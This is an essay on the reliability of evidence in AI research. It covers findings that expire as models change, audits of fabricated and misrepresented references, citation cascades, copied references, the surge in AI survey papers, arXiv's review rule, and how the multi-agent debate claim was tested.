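Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using the same set-ups on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if the trend for September 2026 was a fifth of the original effect or less. By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. A finding could count as expired even if the effect was still strong in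 some models. The 50 were well-known findings about models, so the proportions may not hold for research on agents.

Most of the findings that no longer held were about tasks that models could not do, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long document, while most of those that lasted were about preferences and judgement. For example, models' tendency to favour their own output when judging had grown stronger.

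Success rates, failure rates and costs are likely to go out of date quickly in agent research too. A better model can raise an agent's success rate without any change to the rest of the system, and a provider can change its prices at any time. A review that reports such a figure should also give the model version and the test date.

A flaw in measurement can persist long after performance figures become outdated. A coding benchmark that accepts incorrect programs will accept them from new models too, until someone fixes the benchmark. In the safety-monitor simulation that Dantas and colleagues highlight, the percentages may already be out of date, but the lesson that a monitor's blocking rate does not measure how many tasks end safely should apply to later agents.

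Mechanisms may also last while their effects shrink. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps, cannot recover from a mistake and has the same independent chance of success at each step. It finishes about 36% of its tasks (0.95²⁰) if that chance is 95%, and about 82% if it is 99%. A model that reaches 99% makes the 36% figure obsolete, but errors still accumulate in the same way. Queen and Zou similarly found that the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer that "B is A", had weakened but not disappeared.

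Relative comparisons are less dependable. If two agent designs use the same model, a better model may help both and leave their order unchanged, or it may lack the weakness that made one design useful. One of Queen and Zou's expired findings was that models preferred abstracts written by AI, and the fitted trend had reversed direction. Comparisons between AI and people are especially likely to change, because the AI can improve a great deal while the people stay much the same. The *PLOS One* result about doctoral students is one such comparison, and a trial of developers' productivity with AI tools can become outdated for a similar reason.

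When a newer model gives a different result, the original finding may be out of date, or the original test may have been faulty. Rerunning the test on the original model would help tell which, but the provider may have withdrawn that model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of specific models across 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of cases, the provider had retired the model before publication or had set a retirement date within two years of it. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that date. Researchers can keep copies of open-weight models and run them indefinitely, but these accounted for only 12% of the uses.

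## Whether cited works exist and say what is claimed

A review with recent evidence can still mislead readers if it cites that evidence inaccurately. Each cited work has to exist and support the sentence that cites it. A computer can do most of the checking for existence by looking up identifiers or titles in a database, but to check support, someone has to find the relevant passage in the source and compare it with the claim. Researchers have therefore searched for fabricated references in millions of papers but compared claims with their sources only in much smaller samples.

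### An audit that withdrew its main result

In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) audited 50 arXiv surveys of language models. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced. The second version, from November 2026, withdrew this figure and reported 13 fabricated or probably fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

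For the first version, İlter's software extracted citations from PDF files and looked up any DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or arXiv number. If a citation had neither, the software searched two databases for the title and scored the closest result:

similarity = 100 × (1 − single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other / length of the longer title)

A citation counted as a "phantom" if it scored below 50 or its DOI failed. Of the 5,514 citations, 939 (17.0%) were phantoms.

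The first version's breakdown already undermined this headline. It described 737 of the phantoms as real papers, flagged because of garbled text extraction, and only 48, less than 1% of all the citations, as pure inventions. Yet it argued that 17% was probably a lower bound, and calculated that half of all citations would be unverifiable after about 3.7 generations of surveys citing one another.

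For the second version, İlter took the references from the source files that authors upload to arXiv instead of from PDFs. The new check automatically matched 652 of the 939 phantoms to the works cited. Another 42 were real works with faulty details, grey literature or items the software had not managed to check. İlter reviewed another 37 by hand and found no fabrications. The remaining 208 matched no reference in the surveys and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines.

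When PDF extraction removed the space after a DOI, the software treated the following text as part of the identifier, looked up the whole string and got an error. This explains 116 of the 154 links that the first version marked as broken. For another 33, the software had cut the identifier short.

The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. Those surveys contained 3,079 references, about a third of the total, including nine of the 13 fabrications. The first version thus flagged 939 citations but none of the fabricated references.

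The second version is much more credible, but its interval is too narrow. The formula treats each reference as an independent draw, even though 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys. Without those two surveys the rate would be about 0.02%, so another sample of 50 could easily give a rate outside the interval. Nobody else checked İlter's judgements. For 280 of the 326 verdicts on doubtful references, İlter relied on the automatic search result and knowledge of the literature, without an individual search.

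İlter re-examined the data after a reader, Rafał Wrona, asked a question. The new version corrects the record only for people who see it. A paper that quoted the 17% between January and November will still contain that figure until its authors correct it.

### References assembled from real parts

Most of the fabricated references İlter found combined a real piece of work, such as a method called REPE, with authors, a title, a venue and an identifier that were each plausible but did not belong together.

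In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) reproduce a clear example of a faulty reference from a 2025 paper on computing education. The reference gives the title of a real paper, "Conversing with Copilot", but dates it to 2024 instead of 2023 and lists three people who did not write it. Denny and colleagues found no record of the three publishing together, and one of the names looks like a garbled version of a well-known researcher's. Anyone who searched only for the title would find a real paper and might not notice the errors.

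Checking only the identifier is no safer. Two references in İlter's audit distorted a real work but gave its correct arXiv number. Five others had titles so altered that a search no longer led to the real work, so software that compares author lists would have had no correct list to compare against.

Apparent mismatches can also come from errors in the publisher's database. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records, and 229 of them were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the database.

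A fabricated reference can arise without a language model if an author misremembers details, imports a bad record into their reference software or copies an error from another paper. İlter considers these explanations less likely for the two surveys that contain most of the fabrications, because the same invented co-authors recur in different entries.

### Rates per reference and rates per paper

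The 13 fabricated references İlter found came from four surveys, so 0.14% of the references were fabricated but 8% of the surveys were affected. The surveys averaged 180 references each, and if the fabrications had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 11 surveys. The share of papers with a fabricated reference therefore depends on how long the reference lists are and how much the fabrications cluster, so it is a poor guide to the chance that any one reference is fabricated.

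The largest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). They measured the share of references whose titles they could not match to any known work, and compared it with the share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They did not classify individual references as fabricated. If the share was 0.3% then and is 0.7% now, they attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models. That estimate would also include any increase caused by other changes since 2022 that made real works harder to find.

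By August 2025, the estimated excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that students then searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each archive. The share the students judged to be fabricated was broadly consistent with the estimates. The arXiv figure is higher than İlter's 0.14%, but İlter counted only references that could be shown to be fabricated and studied only 50 papers on one subject.

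Maxim Topaz and colleagues separately audited PubMed Central and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million they verified, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the same figures).

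Much of the gap between Topaz's 0.004% and Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is due to timing, since Topaz's figure includes 2023 and early 2024, when fabrications were rarer. But the gap is still large at similar dates. CIDRAP reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the end of 2025. With about 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, or about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate.

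The methods probably explain much of this. Topaz's team started from the identifier attached to each reference, and about 29 million of the 126 million references it collected are missing from the verified total. Fabricated references without a usable identifier would probably be among them. Zhao and colleagues could include such references, but their excess may also contain real works that the databases lack. The true rate may lie between the two estimates.

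In Topaz's audit, review articles had the highest rate of fabricated references, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers compared with 10.6 for other types. These figures appear to count papers with at least one fabricated reference, because the overall rate of such papers, about 11 per 10,000, falls between them. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which give them more chances to include a fabrication, so their authors may be no more careless with each reference than other authors.

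Two audits of NeurIPS papers show how much the results depend on definition and method. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted in 2025, about 1% of the papers scanned. The data came from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting such references. Its software flagged them and its own staff confirmed them, so the confirmation was not independent. Ansari, working alone, classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details.

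Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from the same year had at least two probable fabrications. Their software looked up each reference in several databases and searched the web for any it could not find. They also counted references to real works with substantially wrong author lists. Ansari's paper count is much lower, even though a paper needed only one fabrication to be included.

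Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Their software first flagged 2,950 papers, and they then checked the suspicious references by hand. Only a tenth of the flagged papers contained a fabrication, so counting every flagged paper would have overstated the problem tenfold. They stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication, so their data cannot give a rate per reference.

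| Audit | Share of references | Share of papers | How findings were confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| İlter, 50 surveys on arXiv | 0.14% | 8% | One person judged doubtful cases |
| Zhao and colleagues, arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | Not comparable | Students checked a sample |
| PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026, reported by CIDRAP | 0.004% | 0.11% | Software with 91% precision |
| Ansari, NeurIPS 2025 | Not given | 1.1% | GPTZero's staff checked flags |
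| Russinovich and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | Usually below 1% | About 5%, with two or more | Software searched the web again |
| Sakai and colleagues, three conferences in 2025 | Not given | 2.6% | The researchers checked flagged papers |
| Denny and colleagues, an education conference in 2026 | Not given | 2.3% | Researchers searched by hand |

The table's percentages don't all count the same thing. Denny and colleagues would count the "Conversing with Copilot" reference, as would Russinovich and colleagues. It would not count for Zhao and colleagues or in the PubMed Central audit, because both look for titles that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues would also miss it because they examined only references whose titles had no close match.

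None of these audits measured reviews of AI agents as a group. The closest evidence comes from the surveys of language models that İlter audited, which suggest that fabricated references are rare in such reviews but concentrated in a few of them. Peer review offers little reassurance, since Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

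### Real works that do not support the claim

A reference can be correct even when the sentence citing it is wrong. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into nine categories and illustrates all but the catch-all category with examples from published papers.

Some authors overstate what a source found. One paper cited a pooled analysis of 97 groups of patients and volunteers for the claim that a high body mass index raises the risk of heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but the analysis had not examined cancer. Other authors present a description as advice. A study of 220 papers found that researchers ran between one and 96 focus groups, with a median of five. The study recommended no number, but a later paper cited it as recommending three. The team behind the study went on to examine 205 articles that referred to it and found that 50.7% presented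 its description as a recommendation.

Authors may also drop a condition that limits a finding. A letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Others cited it as evidence that opioids were not addictive, including for patients who took them at home. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 analysis which found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

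An agent review would make the same mistake if it stated that "safety monitors block 94% of unsafe actions", because the figure Dantas and colleagues highlight was the maximum in a simulation with only two models.

Sometimes a citation points to the wrong source. Liu and colleagues found a paper on organic materials in electronics that cited a study of how male moths respond to female pheromones. A fault in resolving DOIs had led thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study. All of these references would pass an existence check, because the moth study is real.

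Reports of the fabrication audits also contain mistakes. CIDRAP writes that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references, while 246 had at least three. But 2,564 and 246 add up to 2,810, which CIDRAP elsewhere gives as the total number of affected papers, so 2,564 must be the number with one or two. A review that repeated CIDRAP's sentence would be wrong even though it accurately cited a real article.

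### How often citations misrepresent their sources

The best-known measurements come from medicine. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis in which Jergas and Baethge combined studies that had compared citing sentences with their sources. It estimated that 25.4% of citations contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one. Results from individual studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%.

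Part of this range may reflect how strict the assessors were. In one example from Liu and colleagues' data, a new dataset is cited as having 300 more annotations than an older one, when the difference is 278. The annotators called this an error, but a language model treated it as a reasonable approximation. When two annotators independently classified small samples of citations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 and 0.63, so even experienced researchers disagree about some cases.

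None of these measurements covers reviews of AI. Liu and colleagues' data come mostly from machine learning, and 65% of their 1,453 citations are incorrect. That figure doesn't show how often citations in real papers are wrong, because annotators created most of the errors by altering correct citations to make test cases. In computing education, Denny and colleagues mention an earlier study that found authors did not always accurately represent the conclusions of papers they cited, but they give no rate.

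The medical figures can still show why a reference list with no fabrications is weak evidence that a review is reliable. Suppose a review makes one claim from each of 180 references. At İlter's rate, it would contain 0.26 fabricated references on average, so most such reviews would have none. At the medical rate for major errors, it would misrepresent about 21 of its sources. Even if major errors were a tenth as common in AI reviews, it would misrepresent about two, eight times the expected number of fabrications. Zhao and colleagues also describe misused real citations as more common than fabricated ones, though they did not measure the misuse.

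Peer reviewers are unlikely to catch most of these errors. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience who had published at a leading conference on AI or human-computer interaction in 2026. Asked what made it hard to check whether citations supported claims, 88% chose lack of time, 63% the difficulty of finding the exact statement in the source, and 40% restricted access to the cited papers. Fewer than 5% of the people contacted completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most reviewers.

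Conferences also give reviewers little guidance on checking citations. Fang and colleagues examined reviewer instructions from six conferences and found that none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Of the 188 survey respondents who had read such instructions, only 14 recalled detailed advice on this.

In separate interviews with 12 reviewers, some said they focused on the citations behind a paper's main comparisons and skipped those in the background or related-work sections if the argument seemed reasonable. A review article mostly describes other people's work, so reviewers who checked one this way could leave most of its claims unchecked.

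## How repeated citation makes a claim look established

A misquotation does limited harm while it stays in one paper, but it does more harm when other authors take the claim from that paper instead of the original study. Each new citation in this chain, called a citation cascade, makes the claim look better supported without adding any evidence.

### From a qualified finding to an accepted fact

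The safety-monitor simulation that Dantas and colleagues highlight could start a chain of citations that makes a claim look established. Suppose a paper about a new agent cites the simulation for the claim that monitors block 94% of unsafe actions. The reference is correct, but the paper omits that this was the highest figure from a test of only two models. Someone writing a review then copies the reference without opening the original study, and states that monitors prevent most unsafe behaviour. Later papers cite the review for the view that monitoring works. Anyone who checks their reference will find the statement in the review, and will have to follow the review's own reference to learn that it all rests on one simulation.

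This can happen without anyone in the chain being dishonest. A background sentence has little room to state the conditions on a finding, and people read reviews so that they don't have to read every primary study.

The 1980 letter on opioid addiction probably spread in much the same way. Anyone who opened it could have seen that it covered only hospital patients, but authors who had already read its claim in several other papers, without that condition, may have seen no reason to check.

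Other cascades are harder to detect because the cited papers do support the claim, and the contrary evidence is in papers that few people cite.

### A belief about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and that it injures them. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles presented the claim as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

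Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed β amyloid or its precursors in the patients' muscle. He recorded what each paper stated and which papers it cited in support, 675 citations in all. A second researcher checked his records for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

The four primary studies that had become authorities for the claim all came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other primary studies weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Another two, from the laboratory that had produced the supportive studies, reported that some of the molecules also appeared in regenerating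 muscle in other diseases, so their presence was not specific to this one.

The four supportive studies received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical studies received about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The bias depended on the result rather than on who obtained it, since authors cited the laboratory's supportive papers and neglected its critical ones. The laboratory's own researchers never cited one of their critical papers again, although they cited other primary studies of β amyloid 104 times.

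The claim also spread by what Greenberg calls amplification, in which authors support it by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. He measured this by counting citation paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly when papers cite one another, so the number of paths doesn't measure the amount of evidence, but it does help identify the papers the network depended on. Four reviews by one research group carried 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. No review mentioned the critical data, so an author who learned the subject from reviews might never have heard of them.

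Some claims changed as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage, presenting the hypothesis as fact without any new experiment. Twenty-seven papers made some version of this claim about timing, and nine of the 37 citations supporting it were to papers that did not discuss timing. In another case, a study of five patients found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as support for the claim, and over ten years those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

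Greenberg then simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also cited the equivalent critical evidence available at the time. In this network, five of the six neglected studies became authorities alongside the supportive ones. Selective citation was therefore enough to explain why the claim looked settled.

The analysis cannot show whether the claim is true, because Greenberg did no experiments on muscle. It also covers only one claim, so it cannot show how common such cascades are. The imbalance was probably unusual. In research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a much milder bias, with publications that concluded the chemical was harmful 1.5 times more likely to be cited than negative ones. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a pattern closer to the one Greenberg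 found, among 51 follow-up studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. Those studies cited one another heavily, but an article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations.

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's method to the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of global freshwater withdrawals. They collected 3,693 documents that made these claims or were cited for them. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support provided original data. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended in a document that gave no data or source, or that did not contain the number. The earliest primary source they found for the 40% figure was a projection of how much of the grain supply, rather than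 all crops, would have to come from irrigation in 2000.

Puy and colleagues also calculated from the available data that irrigation's share is between 18% and 50% for the main grains and between 45% and 90% for water. Four-fifths of their simulations for grain gave less than 40%, but both familiar numbers remain possible. Finding that a claim has spread through a cascade is a good reason to look for the data behind it, but doesn't refute it.

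### Copied references

Researchers can use misprints to estimate how often authors cite work without consulting it. In *Read before you cite!*, from the early 2000s, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper. They found 196 with a misprint in the volume, page number or year, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Two authors are unlikely to make the same misprint independently, so most of the repeats must have come from copying.

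Their simplest estimate assumes that the 45 authors who introduced the misprints had taken the details from the original paper, and that the other 151 had copied someone else's reference. The share who consulted the original, R, is then the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total number of misprints, T:

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

Some of the 45 may also have been copying and mistyped what they copied. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for this with a model in which each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper chosen at random. The author then takes the details from the original with probability R and otherwise copies them, and in either case may add a new misprint. If N is the total number of citations, the model gives, in the long run:

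R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

This lowers the estimate for the 1973 paper slightly, to 22%. Simulations that allowed for the limited number of citations gave 15%. When the researchers combined twelve well-known physics papers, R had a median of 18% and a 95% probability of being below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

The inference is reasonable for authors who repeated a misprint. It is riskier for everyone else, because more than 95% of the citations to the 1973 paper were correct, and a correct reference looks the same whether or not its author copied it. The estimate is also sensitive to a few common misprints. Leaving out the one that appeared 78 times would raise the simple estimate of R from 23% to 37% (44/118).

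Simkin and Roychowdhury tested some other objections. Some authors had repeated their own misprints, and adjusting for this raised R from 23% to 29%. The citation database had also introduced errors. When they looked up 88 citations that were misprinted in the database, 16 were correct in the original articles.

Someone who copies a reference from another paper's list may have read the cited article carefully and copied the details only to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought it natural to assume that people who copy references have not read the paper, but they acknowledged that they could not prove it.

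In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of repetition in AI research. They checked 2.2 million citations in papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cited a paper on a training method called AugMix by the same wrong title, which ended with "under data shift", words not in the real title. Google Scholar listed 220 citations to the wrong version.

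The 16 sets of authors may not have copied the wrong title from one another. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, returned that title, so each set could have pressed the button without seeing the other papers. Xu and colleagues did trace copying for a different reference, which they do not name. A paper at a leading conference cited a work with incorrect details, and later papers copied the faulty reference.

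They also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. 72.6% said they mostly use Google Scholar's "cite" button to prepare references, and only 4.8% said they copy entries from other papers. 41.5% admitted pasting references in BibTeX, a standard format for reference data, without checking them. If these answers are accurate, authors now rely on the same few databases more than on one another's reference lists, and an error in one database can reach many papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method would still count most of those authors as copying.

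In the same survey, 13 of the 75 respondents who used AI tools for research (17.3%) said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

### How much ten agreeing reviews are worth

Ten reviews that agree are strong evidence if each reached its conclusion independently. If they relied on the same studies, or on each other, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

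Statistics offers a way to work out how much this matters. Suppose *n* reviews each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a team of agents outperforms a single agent. Each estimate's error has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

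The effective number is the number of independent reviews whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If we assume a correlation of 0.65 between reviews, ten reviews provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5.

| Assumed correlation between errors | Effective number, 10 reviews | Effective number, 100 reviews |
|---:|---:|---:|
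| 0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding more reviews of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of independent reviews can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of just 0.1, any number of reviews carries at most the weight of ten independent ones.

Nobody has measured *r*, the correlation between errors, for reviews of AI agents, and counting their shared references would not measure it. Two reviews could share 65% of their references but base a particular claim on different experiments, so their errors on that claim might be nearly independent. Or they could share only one reference in a hundred, and it could be the only source for the claim. Errors can also be correlated without shared references. If a coding benchmark accepts incorrect programs, every study that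 uses it may overstate how well agents perform, and so will reviews of those studies.

The formula also applies to numerical estimates, whereas reviews often state their conclusions in words. To see how much support such a conclusion has, a reader can trace it back through each review and count the separate primary studies. If all ten reviews lead to one experiment, the conclusion rests on that experiment's data alone. The reviews' agreement adds support only if some of the reviewers examined the experiment and judged it sound.

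### The growth of AI surveys

Computer scientists have been writing many more reviews, which they usually call surveys. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) counted 10,063 on arXiv from 2020 to 2024, with faster growth from around 2022–2023. Their title, *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compares the surge in surveys to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. In one example, more than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, appeared within about a month.

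The count is approximate because Lin and colleagues selected papers whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy". This method can include a questionnaire study or a paper about software that analyses customer reviews, and it misses literature reviews without such words in their titles.

Lin and colleagues also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic. On average, two surveys shared about 60–70% of their references. Lin and colleagues consider this more overlap than one might expect from authors working independently. They suggest the surveys could have drawn on a common AI-generated source, but do not treat the overlap as proof.

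The figure is hard to interpret without a clear comparison group, because careful authors surveying the same narrow topic should cite many of the same papers. Showing that AI tools had increased the overlap would require similar surveys written without them, preferably on the same topic and of similar length. We also can't infer much about the other 10,000 from ten surveys on one topic. The overlap does show that these ten were not based on separate readings of the literature, whether people or AI tools wrote them.

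The evidence that AI wrote more of the surveys is also weak. Lin and colleagues ran the surveys through an open-source detector and found that average scores rose after 2022. But detectors can misclassify the ordinary style of a review as machine-written. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) found this in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* when they tested two other detection methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which came out before ChatGPT. One method, which estimates the share of AI-written papers in a group from the adjectives they use, attributed 13.1% of the reviews to language models but only 1.9% of the other papers. The other, a commercial detector called Pangram, produced no false positives.

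Lin and colleagues worry that surveys will start citing one another and so give weak work more prominence. Greenberg found this kind of amplification, but Lin and colleagues present it as a risk and did not trace any citations to check whether it was happening. They propose replacing one-off surveys with continuously updated ones.

### arXiv's rule on reviews

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must supply proof of this. The Decoder reported that arXiv described this as a change in moderation practice, not a new policy, because such papers had never been among its officially accepted types and moderators had admitted them at their discretion.

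arXiv's case for the rule was that language models had made these papers quick to produce. It was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the announcement quoted by 404 Media. Reviews had once been few and mostly good, so moderators could afford to make exceptions for them. arXiv has no capacity to assess quality in depth, and it wanted its volunteers to spend their time on papers with new results.

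Elazar and Antoniak tested part of this argument. They used titles and abstracts to sort computer science papers into reviews, which included position papers, and other papers. Pangram flagged 43.3% of the 2025 reviews as AI-written, compared with 23.3% of the other papers. But they estimated that there were only about 12,000 reviews that year, compared with 141,000 other papers. By their count, 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers were AI-written, so the rule would not affect most of the AI-written papers.

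These counts are somewhat lower than the percentages imply. Applying 23.3% to 141,000 papers would give nearly 33,000, though the ratio would still be about six to one. Checking only abstracts also overestimates the use of AI. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. None of these results can separate papers that a model wrote from papers whose authors used a model to improve the English.

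Elazar and Antoniak's argument is strong if arXiv wanted to keep out AI-written text, but weaker if it wanted to save moderators' time. Reviews made up about 8% of the papers, and some may take longer to judge than a routine experiment. Elazar and Antoniak had data only on papers that arXiv had posted, so they could not see how many reviews moderators were already rejecting. Still, the rule did not solve the workload problem. According to Boboris, submissions in September 2026, nearly a year after the rule took effect, generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

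The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category as reviews or position papers, compared with 23.4% in software engineering, 15.8% in artificial intelligence and 2.4% in computer vision. The share was 59.7% among papers that the OpenAlex index labels as safety research. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers, though that would happen only if none of the affected papers passed peer review elsewhere. Even so, the rule probably affects work on the safety and governance of agents more than work on their performance.

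Waiting for peer review also makes a review older when it reaches readers. If a review spent as long at a journal as the median article in Gabashvili's sample, the rule would delay its posting on arXiv by about four and a half months. Avasthi objects more broadly that supporters of open science were "starting to build journals by accident" when they responded to AI with more gatekeeping.

Authors can also post their reviews elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit such papers there, where they can get a DOI immediately. A review that arXiv rejects may therefore still be available to cite, though fewer people are likely to come across it.

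Peer review may remove some of the annotated bibliographies, since a referee can easily see that a paper has no argument. It is less likely to stop a cascade, because few referees compare a review's claims with its sources. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors in any subject risk a year's suspension from arXiv if a paper contains unchecked model output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Enforcing this rule could catch a fabricated reference, but not a real one copied from another review along with a mistaken account of what the study found.

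## Three claims about AI tools and agents, traced from source to later tests

People who follow AI have probably read that several agents debating reason better than one, that AI tools slow experienced developers by 19%, or that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Each claim comes from a real source, and people who repeat it usually get the number right, but they tend to leave out something different about each claim. Later evidence has not supported the claims equally.

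### Several agents debating reason better than one

Du and colleagues made the first claim in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In their method, several copies of a language model answer a question independently. Then, for a fixed number of rounds, each copy reads the others' answers and may revise its own. The copies are agents only in a loose sense, because they exchange text but use no tools.

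Du and colleagues ran their main experiments with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. On grade-school maths problems, a single answer was right 77% of the time, a majority vote among three independent answers 81%, and debate 85%. But a debate with three copies and two rounds produces six answers, twice as many as the vote had. Debate's four-point lead over voting was also about equal to the standard error on each score. The experiment gave good evidence that debate beats a single answer, but couldn't show whether the improvement came from the discussion or the extra answers.

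Later papers often shorten this result. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) says early systems showed that debate "could improve performance on factual and mathematical benchmarks", but doesn't say what debate was compared with. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) includes the comparison, saying that debate "reportedly improves reasoning and factuality over single-model inference". Both papers go on to challenge the claim, so their readers won't be misled, but a review that copied the sentence from *The Cost of Consensus* would leave out the most important condition, that the improvement was over a single model.

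Citations can also make a study look weaker than it was. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) says the original debate study used "single-model baselines", which omits the study's three-answer vote.

The missing control is a budget-matched comparison, in which each method gets the same amount of computation. Debate is usually compared with self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Wunderlich and colleagues cite an early example from 2024, in which Huang and colleagues found that debate did no better than self-consistency on grade-school maths when both generated the same number of answers.

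Ferreira and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in September 2026, with 23 open-weight models, most of them small. In their standard debate, three copies of a model each answered in three rounds, for a total of nine answers. The control was a majority vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three tasks and made no real difference on simple arithmetic, where the models already scored above 90%. It tied with the nine-answer vote on three of the four tasks and lost to it by 2.3 points on commonsense questions.

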